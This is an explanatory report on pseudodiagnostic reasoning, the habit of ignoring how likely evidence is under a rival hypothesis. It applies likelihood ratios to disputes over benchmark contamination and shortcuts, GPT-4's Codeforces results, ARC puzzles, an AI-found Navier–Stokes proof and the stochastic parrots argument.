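# Pseudodiagnostic reasoning in debates over what large language models can do and understand

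## What pseudodiagnosticity is and how to measure what evidence is worth

Pseudodiagnosticity is the error of asking only how well a fact fits one hypothesis, and never how likely the same fact would be if a rival hypothesis were true. The fact then seems to distinguish between the two hypotheses when it may not. The psychologists Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo described the error under this name in 1979, after an experiment on how people choose information.

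Arguments about large language models offer many opportunities for pseudodiagnostic reasoning. Suppose a model answers most of the questions on a medical licensing exam correctly, and an observer concludes that it can reason about patients. A model that could reason about patients would do well, but so might a model whose training text included the exam. The observer has considered only the first possibility. A sceptic makes the same mistake by concluding that a model cannot reason because it failed a puzzle, without asking how often a capable reasoner would fail under the same conditions.

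A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Its training cutoff is the date after which little or nothing entered the training data. Researchers compare models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a good exam mark is strong evidence that a person understands a subject, such as game theory, because exam writers know how people misunderstand it and set questions that nobody with those misunderstandings can pass. A model that misunderstands the subject in other ways may pass without understanding it.

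This can happen through contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, note that most benchmarks are fully public and that copies of their questions are all over the internet. Contamination makes memorisation possible, meaning that the model recalls an answer from training text instead of working it out. A model may still work out an answer that its training data contained. A model can also use a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. If exam writers tend to make the correct option the longest one, picking the longest option is a shortcut.

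Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) built a medical exam to separate such explanations. Its questions are about the Glianorex, an organ the researchers invented and wrote textbooks about. A model that scores well without access to those textbooks cannot be recalling facts about the organ, so it must be using something else, such as clues in the wording.

The word "pseudodiagnosticity" comes from psychology. This report applies it to the disputes over the exam and coding scores of OpenAI's GPT-4, the description of models as "stochastic parrots", and Apple's 2025 puzzle study, but the disputants describe their complaints in other terms. Leivada (2024), for instance, warns against "unlicensed generalizations", in which people take a model's success at one task as a sign of wider ability because it would be such a sign in a human.

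### The experiments

Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, described the 1979 task and ran a version of it again. A diver has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It comes from Coral Island or Shell Island, and each island has registered about 1,000 pots, so neither starts out as the better guess. A museum on each island will give the percentage of local pots that have a certain feature, one feature per phone call. The participant gets two calls, and makes them by peeling stickers off a printed table. All the numbers start out hidden. On the first problem, the ones that matter were these:

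| Feature of the pot | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Each number is a likelihood, the probability of a datum (here a feature of the pot) if a particular hypothesis is true. A participant who uses both calls on Coral Island learns that most of its pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles. Shell's figure is higher in both rows, so both features are evidence for Shell, even though the Coral figures alone seem to favor Coral. By the experimenters' analysis, only a pair from the same row is useful, because it shows on which island the feature is more common.

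Of the 87 students in the control group, 20% chose a same-row pair on the first problem and 33% on the fourth, although they learned the right answer after every problem. The feedback did some harm, since 41 of these students named the right island on the third problem after choosing a pair from different rows, and none of them chose a same-row pair on the fourth. A second group had to peel a third sticker after each answer, which guaranteed that they saw one complete row, and the share of them choosing a same-row pair rose from 26% to 71%.

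Later experimenters changed the task by revealing one likelihood at the start and letting participants ask for just one more. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) recounts a 1982 study of this kind with 65 advanced medical students. The students read that 84% of patients with disease A have a rash, and had to decide whether a patient with a rash and a fever had disease A or disease B. Each student did two problems, and only 11 asked for the matching figure for the rival disease both times.

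Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993) used the same design with a problem about a car, and *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing* (Feeney, Evans and Venn, 2000) reproduces the wording. Your sister owns either a car X or a car Y. You remember that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems in two years. You learn that 65% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon. If you could have one more figure, which would you want? Most participants (59%) asked what percentage of Xs stay free of major mechanical problems. The answer the experimenters counted as correct, the percentage of Ys that do over 25 miles per gallon, was chosen by 28%, and the other 13% asked about the reliability of Ys.

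Mynatt and colleagues explained the result by attention. A high first number makes X the focal hypothesis, the one a person is thinking about, so the person chooses to learn more about X. They speculated that "people can only think of one hypothesis at a time". If this explanation is right, a low first number ought to shift attention to Y. When they changed 65% to 35%, the share of choices that went to one of the two facts about Y did rise, from 41% to 57%.

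The wording of a problem also affects which evidence people choose. *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection* (Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis, 2010) reports that 51% of Mynatt's participants made the "correct" choice when the problem was which car to buy, and that other researchers later reversed this advantage by rewriting the problems' introductions.

### The objection of 2009

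The experimenters had assumed that the likelihood of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis is worthless without its likelihood under the other. *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, 2009) showed that this is false and that the choice most participants make in the standard task can be the best one.

Their argument starts from a reasoner who wants only to name the right car and has no idea what the three hidden figures are. This reasoner treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each figure, so the average is ½. The two features are independent once the model of car is fixed. If the revealed likelihood is *a* and the prior odds are even, the probability that the car is an X is already *a* / (*a* + ½) before any further search. With *a* = .65, that is .57.

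The best hidden figure to ask for is the one that would, on average, most improve the reasoner's chance of naming the right car. With .65 revealed, asking about the reliability of Xs raises that chance by about .084, while asking for either fact about Ys raises it by about .053. The reliability of Xs helps more because a surprising answer about X can count more heavily against the current guess. For example, if a reasoner puts the probability of X at .60, learning that only 10% of Xs are reliable would raise the probability of Y to about .77, but learning that 90% of Ys do over 25 miles per gallon would raise it only to about .55. With .35 revealed, asking about Ys is better. Either fact about them raises the chance of naming the right car by about .072, compared with about .034 for the reliability of Xs. Most of Mynatt's participants made the better kind of choice both times.

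Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997), in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*, had already argued that revealing a figure changes which choice is best, but they accepted the original analysis for the version that starts with everything hidden. That exception seems doubtful for the pot task, because a participant who had peeled off one sticker and read it was then in much the same position as someone who knows one figure about car X.

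So these experiments do not establish a bias. Crupi and colleagues add that they do not establish good reasoning either, and call the evidence "nondiagnostic", because a person with a crude habit of asking about whichever hypothesis looks more likely would make the same choices.

Weighing the evidence still requires both likelihoods. The ideal reasoner of 2009 also uses both, comparing .65 with ½, its estimate of how probable the car's fuel economy would be if the car were a Y. The participants in the car problem had no grounds for a better estimate than ½. People arguing about a benchmark usually have grounds for a better one. For example, they may know that its questions have been on the internet for years, which should raise their estimate of how often a model without the ability would pass.

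The objection therefore applies to the narrow meaning of pseudodiagnosticity, which concerns what information people seek. The wide meaning concerns how people weigh the information they already have, and it is the one that matters for disputes about language models. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for the habit of considering only how probable an observation is if the favoured hypothesis is true, and points out that someone who does this cannot tell whether the observation is diagnostic. *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing* describes a deluded patient who sees a police car in a busy street and takes it as a sign that the police are after her, even though police cars drive down busy streets whether or not they are looking for her.

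Some evidence for the wide error does not depend on the car problem. Crupi and colleagues review a 1983 study in which participants were told that a party guest belonged to a certain club and had to work out whether the guest was a professor or a business executive. When asked whether it was relevant to know what share of the executives belonged to the club, between 34.5% and 78% said yes, depending on how the researchers set up the question. However, Doherty and colleagues found in their 1996 review that people choose questions well when they can see both likelihoods. A published benchmark score rarely comes with the second likelihood, so the reader has to supply it.

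### Likelihood ratios for a benchmark score

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what to do with the two likelihoods. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H, a rival R and evidence E, it reads:

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = P(H) / P(R) × P(E | H) / P(E | R)

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on H against R after the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours H, one below 1 favours R, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

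H is the hypothesis that a model has some skill, and R is the hypothesis that it is shallow, meaning that it relies on memorisation or shortcuts. The two hypotheses start at even odds. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if skilled | Probability if shallow | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a sound test | .90 | .10 | 9 | 90% |
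| Pass on a contaminated test | .90 | .85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Failure on a sound test | .10 | .90 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Failure on a faulty test | .85 | .95 | 0.89 | 47% |

On a sound test, a skilled model has a .90 chance of passing and a shallow model has a .10 chance, so a pass gives odds of 9 to 1 for skill. Contamination raises the shallow model's chance to .85 and leaves the skilled model's unchanged, so a pass then gives odds of about 1.06 to 1. Someone who looks only at the skilled model's .90 will see no difference between the two cases.

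A critic who shows that a test was contaminated cancels the evidence for skill. The probability that the model has the skill drops from 90% to about 51%, roughly where it stood before the test. To lower it further, the critic needs an observation that would be more likely if the model were shallow. Suppose the model also fails a sound test with new questions, and that failure is worth 9 to 1 against skill. Together with the contaminated pass, it leaves odds of about 8.5 to 1 against (assuming that, given the model's skill or lack of it, one result does not affect the other). All of the evidence against skill comes from the new failure, so contamination alone does not justify concluding that the model lacks the skill.

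The last row of the table shows the problem for a sceptic who treats failure as evidence against skill. If a fault in the test makes a skilled model fail with probability .85, and a shallow one fails with probability .95, then failure gives odds of only about 1.1 to 1 against skill. Faults on this scale do occur. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of a benchmark in which models repair real software. The auditors examined 27.6% of the problems, selected from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of that selection, the share should not be applied to the whole benchmark, but a model's failure on one of the faulty problems is very weak evidence that it cannot program.

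A pass on a faulty test, however, is still evidence of skill. With the numbers in the table, a skilled model passes with probability .15 and a shallow one with probability .05, so a pass favors skill by 3 to 1. The skilled model's low chance of passing doesn't undermine this evidence, because the shallow model's chance is even lower. The same is true of a very hard problem. If a skilled model would solve it one time in 20 and a shallow one only one time in 1,000, a single solution favors skill by 50 to 1.

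People who agree on a likelihood ratio can still disagree about the conclusion. If passing a test favours skill by 9 to 1, an observer who started at odds of 20 to 1 against skill should end at a probability of about 31%, while one who started at 4 to 1 in favour should end at about 97%. Both have read the test correctly, and they would need more evidence of the same kind to agree.

A hypothesis usually has more than one rival, and, as Nickerson observes, each rival has its own likelihood ratio. An exam written after a model's training cutoff makes memorisation an unlikely route to a pass, but it may not make shortcuts any less likely if the new questions follow the same patterns as the old ones. If a skilled model would pass the new exam with probability .9, a model that relies on memorisation with probability .1, and a model that relies on shortcuts with probability .7, then a pass favours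 skill over memorisation by 9 to 1 but over shortcuts by only about 1.3 to 1.

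## High scores read as proof of reasoning: GPT-4 in 2023 and after

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by August researchers had published opposite conclusions about it. A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. Arkoudas (2023) called GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning" in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*.

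### Two verdicts on one model

The Microsoft team argued largely from striking examples. In the best known, GPT-4 drew a recognisable unicorn by writing code in a diagram-drawing language. The team considered the rival hypothesis that GPT-4 was repeating its training text, and tried to devise tasks that were unlikely to appear there. But an example like the unicorn doesn't show how often a model that merely adapts existing code would draw one as good. Readers also can't infer how often GPT-4 fails at similar tasks from a few examples picked for being striking.

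Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected the next day that outsiders couldn't test the claim because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data. He also passed on a worry from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data, in which case a new test might not stay new for long. Marcus thought the claim was hopelessly vague as well, and asked whether a calculator would count as an early and incomplete AGI. The secrecy makes it hard to say how likely GPT-4 would be to draw the unicorn if it were shallow, and the vagueness makes it hard to say how likely that would be if it were an early AGI. Both problems weaken the examples as evidence, but neither is a reason to think GPT-4 copied its unicorn.

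Arkoudas got around the secrecy by writing 21 fairly simple problems, none of which GPT-4 solved. Arkoudas made up most of them and altered existing problems for the rest, such as a classic psychology puzzle about checking a rule, so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them.

Success on new problems is informative because the model has little to recall. Newness helps less in interpreting failure, because a model that fails may reason unreliably rather than not at all. A model that can never solve such problems is certain to fail all 21. If the problems are equally hard and independent, a model that solves half of them would fail all 21 about once in 2.1 million tries, so the result all but rules out dependable skill at problems like these. However, a model that solves one in 20 would fail all 21 with probability .34. The score therefore favours "utterly incapable" over "occasionally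 capable" by only about 3 to 1, and Arkoudas also credits GPT-4 with "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance".

Arkoudas gives more weight to the kind of mistake GPT-4 makes than to its score. Arkoudas argues that GPT-4's explanations were so flawed that a person who consistently gave them under repeated questioning would have to lack basic concepts such as logical entailment. Such mistakes are better evidence than a score, because competent people rarely make them, even when tired or careless. But that judgment is based on experience with people, and a model might fail to apply a concept in one problem and use it properly in the next.

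If such a person also produced many examples of impeccable reasoning, Arkoudas would suspect memorisation or cheating. That suspicion may be right for familiar puzzles, but applying it to every success would fix the likelihood ratio at about 1 in advance, so no performance could count in the model's favour.

### Codeforces before and after the cutoff

Marcus was too pessimistic about testing. Even without access to the training data, anyone can compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021. Codeforces, a programming contest website, regularly publishes new problems, and OpenAI had used it to measure GPT-4's coding ability.

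*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article on AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reported a comparison by the programmer Horace He. Of the problems rated easy, GPT-4 solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones.

Results on the old problems alone cannot distinguish skill from recall. A skilled programmer with a 95% success rate would have a .60 probability of solving all ten, and so would a model that recalls 95% of the solutions it has seen. In the table, "steady skill" means the same success rate on old and recent problems, and "recall" means 95% success on seen problems and 5% on unseen ones.

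| Hypothesis | 10 of 10 old problems | 0 of 10 recent problems | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady skill, 95% success | .60 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 17 trillion |
| Steady skill, 50% success | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Recall | .60 | .60 | .36 |

Of all constant success rates, 50% makes the combined results most likely, with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Under recall, their probability is about .36, so the likelihood ratio is about 376,000 to 1 in favour of recall. The rates of 95% and 5% are chosen to suit the data, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With 80% and 20%, the ratio is still about 12,000 to 1.

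The ratio depends far more on the assumption that the old and recent problems are equally difficult. If the recent ones are harder, so that a skilled model without any recall would solve 80% of the old problems and 30% of the recent ones, the ratio drops to about 118 to 1. A large enough difference in difficulty would reduce it to 1 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor ran a second test that makes rising difficulty a less plausible explanation. They gave GPT-4 easy problems from different times in 2021, and found that it regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Contest problems might get harder over several years, but there is no obvious reason for a jump in that particular week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could also link to the right contest, although the round number was off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have stored something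 about the problem, but this doesn't show that it had stored the solution.

None of this discredits OpenAI's own Codeforces score. As AI Snake Oil noted, OpenAI had used recent problems, and GPT-4 had done very poorly on them. The worry was about the other exams, most of which were public and could not be split by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Changing the names and numbers in a question would defeat this check, and Arkoudas made much the same complaint. The most famous result, a bar exam score in the 90th percentile, may be among the least affected, since OpenAI's mention of outside collaborators suggests that these collaborators put together a new exam. A better objection to that score, also in the article, is that answering bar exam questions is a small part of what lawyers do.

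Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, ran the code GPT-4 wrote for each one, and recorded the share of test cases it passed. As a rough measure of exposure, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers publish code.

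They then estimated how the odds of passing a test case changed with this count among problems of the same difficulty. Before the cutoff the odds ratio was 1.045, meaning that the odds rose by 4.5% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count. After the cutoff it was 1.000, or no change, with a 95% confidence interval of .986 to 1.014. Recall explains why the advantage disappeared. If the much-copied problems had simply been clearer or better written, GPT-4 should have kept doing better on them after the cutoff. However, GPT-4 was no better at reproducing the titles of problems that appeared more often on GitHub, which is odd if it had memorised those problems more thoroughly.

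Roberts and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They asked only for the final answer, without a program. GPT-4 solved none of the more than 70 problems published after its training cutoff. Many good programmers would also fail under that condition, so this result is fairly weak evidence against skill. The same condition makes GPT-4's successes on older problems look more like recall.

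GPT-4 did worse on harder Codeforces problems, both those from before its training cutoff and those from after it. A model that could only recall solutions should do equally badly on all new problems, however easy. GPT-4 instead did worse on new problems roughly as they got harder for people, which suggests that it was working something out. But easy new problems may resemble old ones more closely, so that a model could adapt a remembered solution, and GPT-4's training included a little material from after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues thought the second effect too small to account for the pattern. The Codeforces evidence best supports the view that recall inflated GPT-4's scores on old problems but that GPT-4 could do more than recall.

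### Reworded questions and visual puzzles

Newer models have later cutoffs, so the old problems that once lay safely beyond the cutoff no longer do. Another way to look for memorisation is to change a question's wording and keep its answer. In March 2026 Reddy M and Karmakar did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question so that it described its key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. (The study's breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points, so the exact size is uncertain.)

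Reddy M and Karmakar write that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no fall in score. But an indirect description adds a step, so a person who knew the subject well might lose a few points too, and the study has no human comparison to show how many. The largest falls, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, which the researchers connect to high contamination in related subjects. The connection is loose, because their own web search found the most contamination in science and technical subjects and the least in the humanities, yet ethics fell far more than mathematics, which lost only 5.1 points.

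The remaining 54.5% accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models were not relying entirely on the exact wording. This does not show that they reasoned their way to the answers, because a model could remember the fact or recognise the right option however the question is phrased. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall (58.8% before rewording and 59.4% after), which may mean that it is robust to rewording, or only that it does well on questions it has reworded itself.

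DeepSeek-R1's results show how easily researchers can come to favour memorisation as an explanation. The model scored 29% on the original questions, close to guessing. When the researchers hid a wrong answer option and asked for its text, the model gave a partial match 76.6% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but never an exact one. They concluded that it had memorised the benchmark in a "distributed" form. But memorising a test should raise the score, and a scoring fault could explain the whole pattern. If the model gave its answers within long replies, a program looking for exact matches would find none, even if the replies contained many of the right words.

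Examining how a model gets its answer can be more informative than changing the question. In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after a change, then applies it to a new grid. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 88%, and ARC's creator, François Chollet, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores reflect the reasoning they seem to show. They gave o3 and two other models 480 simpler puzzles of the same type and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid.

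With the grids written as numbers, o3 got about 76% right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent numbers, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours.

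This shortcut makes a correct grid weaker evidence that a model has the humanlike concepts ARC is supposed to test. Claude still had to find a pattern that fitted all the examples, which is a kind of reasoning rather than recall, though not the intended kind. The comparison with people is also imperfect, since people given rows of numbers might take similar shortcuts. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Nearly three quarters of o3's correct grids did not come with a faulty or unintended rule.

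When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as images and let it run code, it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for example. Seeing the grid correctly is an auxiliary factor, meaning something that affects performance but isn't the ability being tested. Judging o3 by its grids alone would underestimate its grasp of the rules when the puzzles were images and overestimate it when they were text.

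### The Navier–Stokes proof

An unsolved problem is a cleaner test of memorisation than any benchmark. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to settle whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, dated September 8, that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its correctness is not in question.

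A system limited to simple memorisation had almost no chance of producing this proof, because no solution had been published. A system that can reason might also have been likely to fail at such a hard problem, but the proof still strongly favours reasoning over memorisation. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, so an estimate of their success rate should include all those attempts. The extra attempts don't support the memorisation hypothesis, because the other problems had no known solutions either.

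The proof is evidence about a system that included people as well as AI agents. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them a solution that other agents had found for a related problem, and used a coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The system was also built more than three years after GPT-4, so the proof does not strengthen the 2023 argument based on GPT-4's unicorn drawing.

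A more complex alternative explanation holds up better. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published two months earlier, describes computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that models work by "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, a model stitches together pieces that resemble its training data, which might produce a new proof if the pieces are good enough and something checks the result. But if approximate retrieval can produce a correct proof that had escaped mathematicians for decades, it is hard to say what it predicts that reasoning doesn't. To test the view, someone would have to name in advance the kinds of new problem that models should fail on.

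The dispute over credit concerns another rival explanation, prior exposure to the method. There was almost certainly some exposure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had published ways of combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained that each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow then amplifies. Their approach required an outside force that was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found these papers. But they still had to get from a rough force to a smooth one, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed.

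The quarrel is about unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already reached a smooth force for the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he saw OpenAI's use of a force as "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else was known to be taking that route.

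Agents that had never seen the drafts could well have chosen the same route, because the method was already in print and OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. OpenAI does say that rumours of a solved Millennium problem prompted its effort, and that it later connected those rumours with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a later, firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Buckmaster has said it is unclear whether OpenAI used the data,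 and has accused nobody.

Even a leak would not have given OpenAI's agents a finished proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof for Euler and an unchecked one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs, so their drafts could have saved the agents much work. If they did, the agents would have contributed less and the proof would be weaker evidence of reasoning, but the agents would still have had to take a hard step themselves.

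In November the pair removed the outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits them with heavily AI-assisted work on the Navier-Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, on the Euler equations. By then OpenAI's proof was public and expert mathematicians were working alongside the models, so it is harder to tell how much of the reasoning the models did.

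## Success ruled out as evidence: the stochastic parrots argument

The best-known argument against treating a model's success as understanding predates GPT-4. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, meaning as the link between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and understanding as recovering that intent. Intents usually concern something outside language, as "Open the window!" concerns a window. A model that learns only to predict text has no access to the intents or the windows, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how words connect to them, however much text it is given.

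They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and cannot help.

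The argument takes its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the social and environmental costs of large models. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and without reference to meaning, which makes it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means involving chance). The model's text seems coherent partly because readers interpret it as they do other language, by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, even if there is no speaker.

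This is a good reason to distrust impressions. If readers find fluent text meaningful whether or not its source understands it, the likelihood ratio of their impression is close to 1. It is a weaker reason to discount a scored test. Bender, Gebru and colleagues write that no actual language understanding takes place when models do well on tests of it, and they cite experiments that removed accidental clues from such tests. In one experiment, the score of Google's BERT model on a test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance. That is strong evidence that BERT had used a shortcut on that test. Extending the conclusion to other models and tests also requires the theoretical argument about form.

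### Definitions and predictions

Part of that argument is conceptual, so no test score could refute it. If understanding requires a training history that connects words to things, a model without that history does not understand, even if it answers every question perfectly. Someone who disagrees has to challenge this definition of understanding.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail any sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and one of its five answers began by advising A to "take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They argued that this problem was beyond any pure language model.

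Today's chatbots handle both requests easily, and a request for a proof about fluid flow is more novel than one for a weapon made of sticks. But these successes don't straightforwardly refute the argument, which covers systems trained only on form. Bender and Koller allow that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code paired with tests of what the code should output. Companies now train models on both. A sceptic can therefore say that the argument was right but no longer applies, and in that case cannot use it to dismiss what current models do.

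When Bender and Koller wrote, researchers had begun to build translation programs that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They granted that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it would mean accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be true, and they deserve credit for raising the case in advance. But a sceptic who responds to every success this way turns a prediction into a definition, and no success can then count as evidence of understanding.

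Another common prediction is that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between their training examples. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replied that text varies in so many ways that virtually any new input falls outside the range of the examples. If so, the prediction is either already false or too vague to test.

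### Rushing's objection

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes a rule of evidence to Bender and her co-authors and to Gary Marcus: behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is some theoretical reason to think it is.

On the crudest reading of the argument, passing a test never raises confidence that a model understands, but failing one lowers it. This violates what philosophers call the reflection principle, which requires a person's present confidence to equal the average of their possible confidence levels after the result, weighted by the probability of each result. Someone who expects a test to lower their confidence on average already has reason to be less confident.

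Suppose an observer thinks there is a .3 probability that a model understands English and a .6 probability that it will pass a test. The observer plans to stay at .3 after a pass and drop to .1 after a failure. The expected belief is .6 × .3 + .4 × .1 = .22, which is lower than the observer's current .3. If a failure justifies a drop to .1, a pass must raise the belief to about .43.

The rise and the drop need not be the same size. If the observer had put the chance of a pass at .95, a failure could still lower the belief to .1, while a pass would raise it only to about .31. A sceptic can therefore consistently give failures a lot of weight and passes almost none, but only if they expected the model to pass rather than fail.

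Rushing doubts that anyone really means the crude rule, and offers a more charitable version. Behaviour alone is no evidence of understanding, but it becomes evidence in combination with a theoretical feature such as grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. Let H mean that a system understands, E that it passes a test, and A that it has grounding. The charitable rule has four conditions:

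1. P(H | E) = P(H). A pass by itself does not change belief in understanding.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system is grounded, a pass raises that belief.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If it is ungrounded, a failure lowers it.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Once a system has passed, learning that it is grounded raises belief further.

Rushing proves that these conditions imply P(A | not E) > P(A | E), meaning that grounding is more probable after a failure than after a pass. The following invented numbers show why.

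| | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of understanding if grounded | .80 | .60 |
| Probability of understanding if ungrounded | .20 | .10 |
| Probability of grounding | .17 | .40 |
| Overall probability of understanding | .30 | .30 |

The overall probability is an average of the first two rows, weighted by how likely grounding is. Both rows are higher after a pass, but the first condition requires the average to stay at .30, which is possible only if a pass makes grounding less likely. Rushing points out that a trash can that fails to answer questions should then seem more likely to have grounding. Sceptics believe the opposite, since they think grounding helps to produce intelligent behaviour.

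A defender might reject the third condition because an ungrounded system cannot understand at all, which is close to Bender and Koller's view. The second row of the table would then contain zeros. The problem would remain, because .80 is still higher than .60 and the average must stay the same. The problem disappears only if the defender is certain that the system is ungrounded. That position is consistent, but it makes both passes and failures irrelevant.

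The better response is to drop the first condition and treat a pass as weak evidence. Rushing argues that this leads to a dilemma. If a pass and a failure lead to nearly the same degree of belief, the strange result about grounding usually still follows. If they don't, passes must have been almost certain, which would mean that sophisticated behaviour is common.

Both halves of the dilemma seem answerable. Fluent answers are common among language models, even if they are rare elsewhere. And someone who starts out thinking that grounding is very improbable can, without contradiction, become very slightly more confident of both grounding and understanding when a model passes a test.

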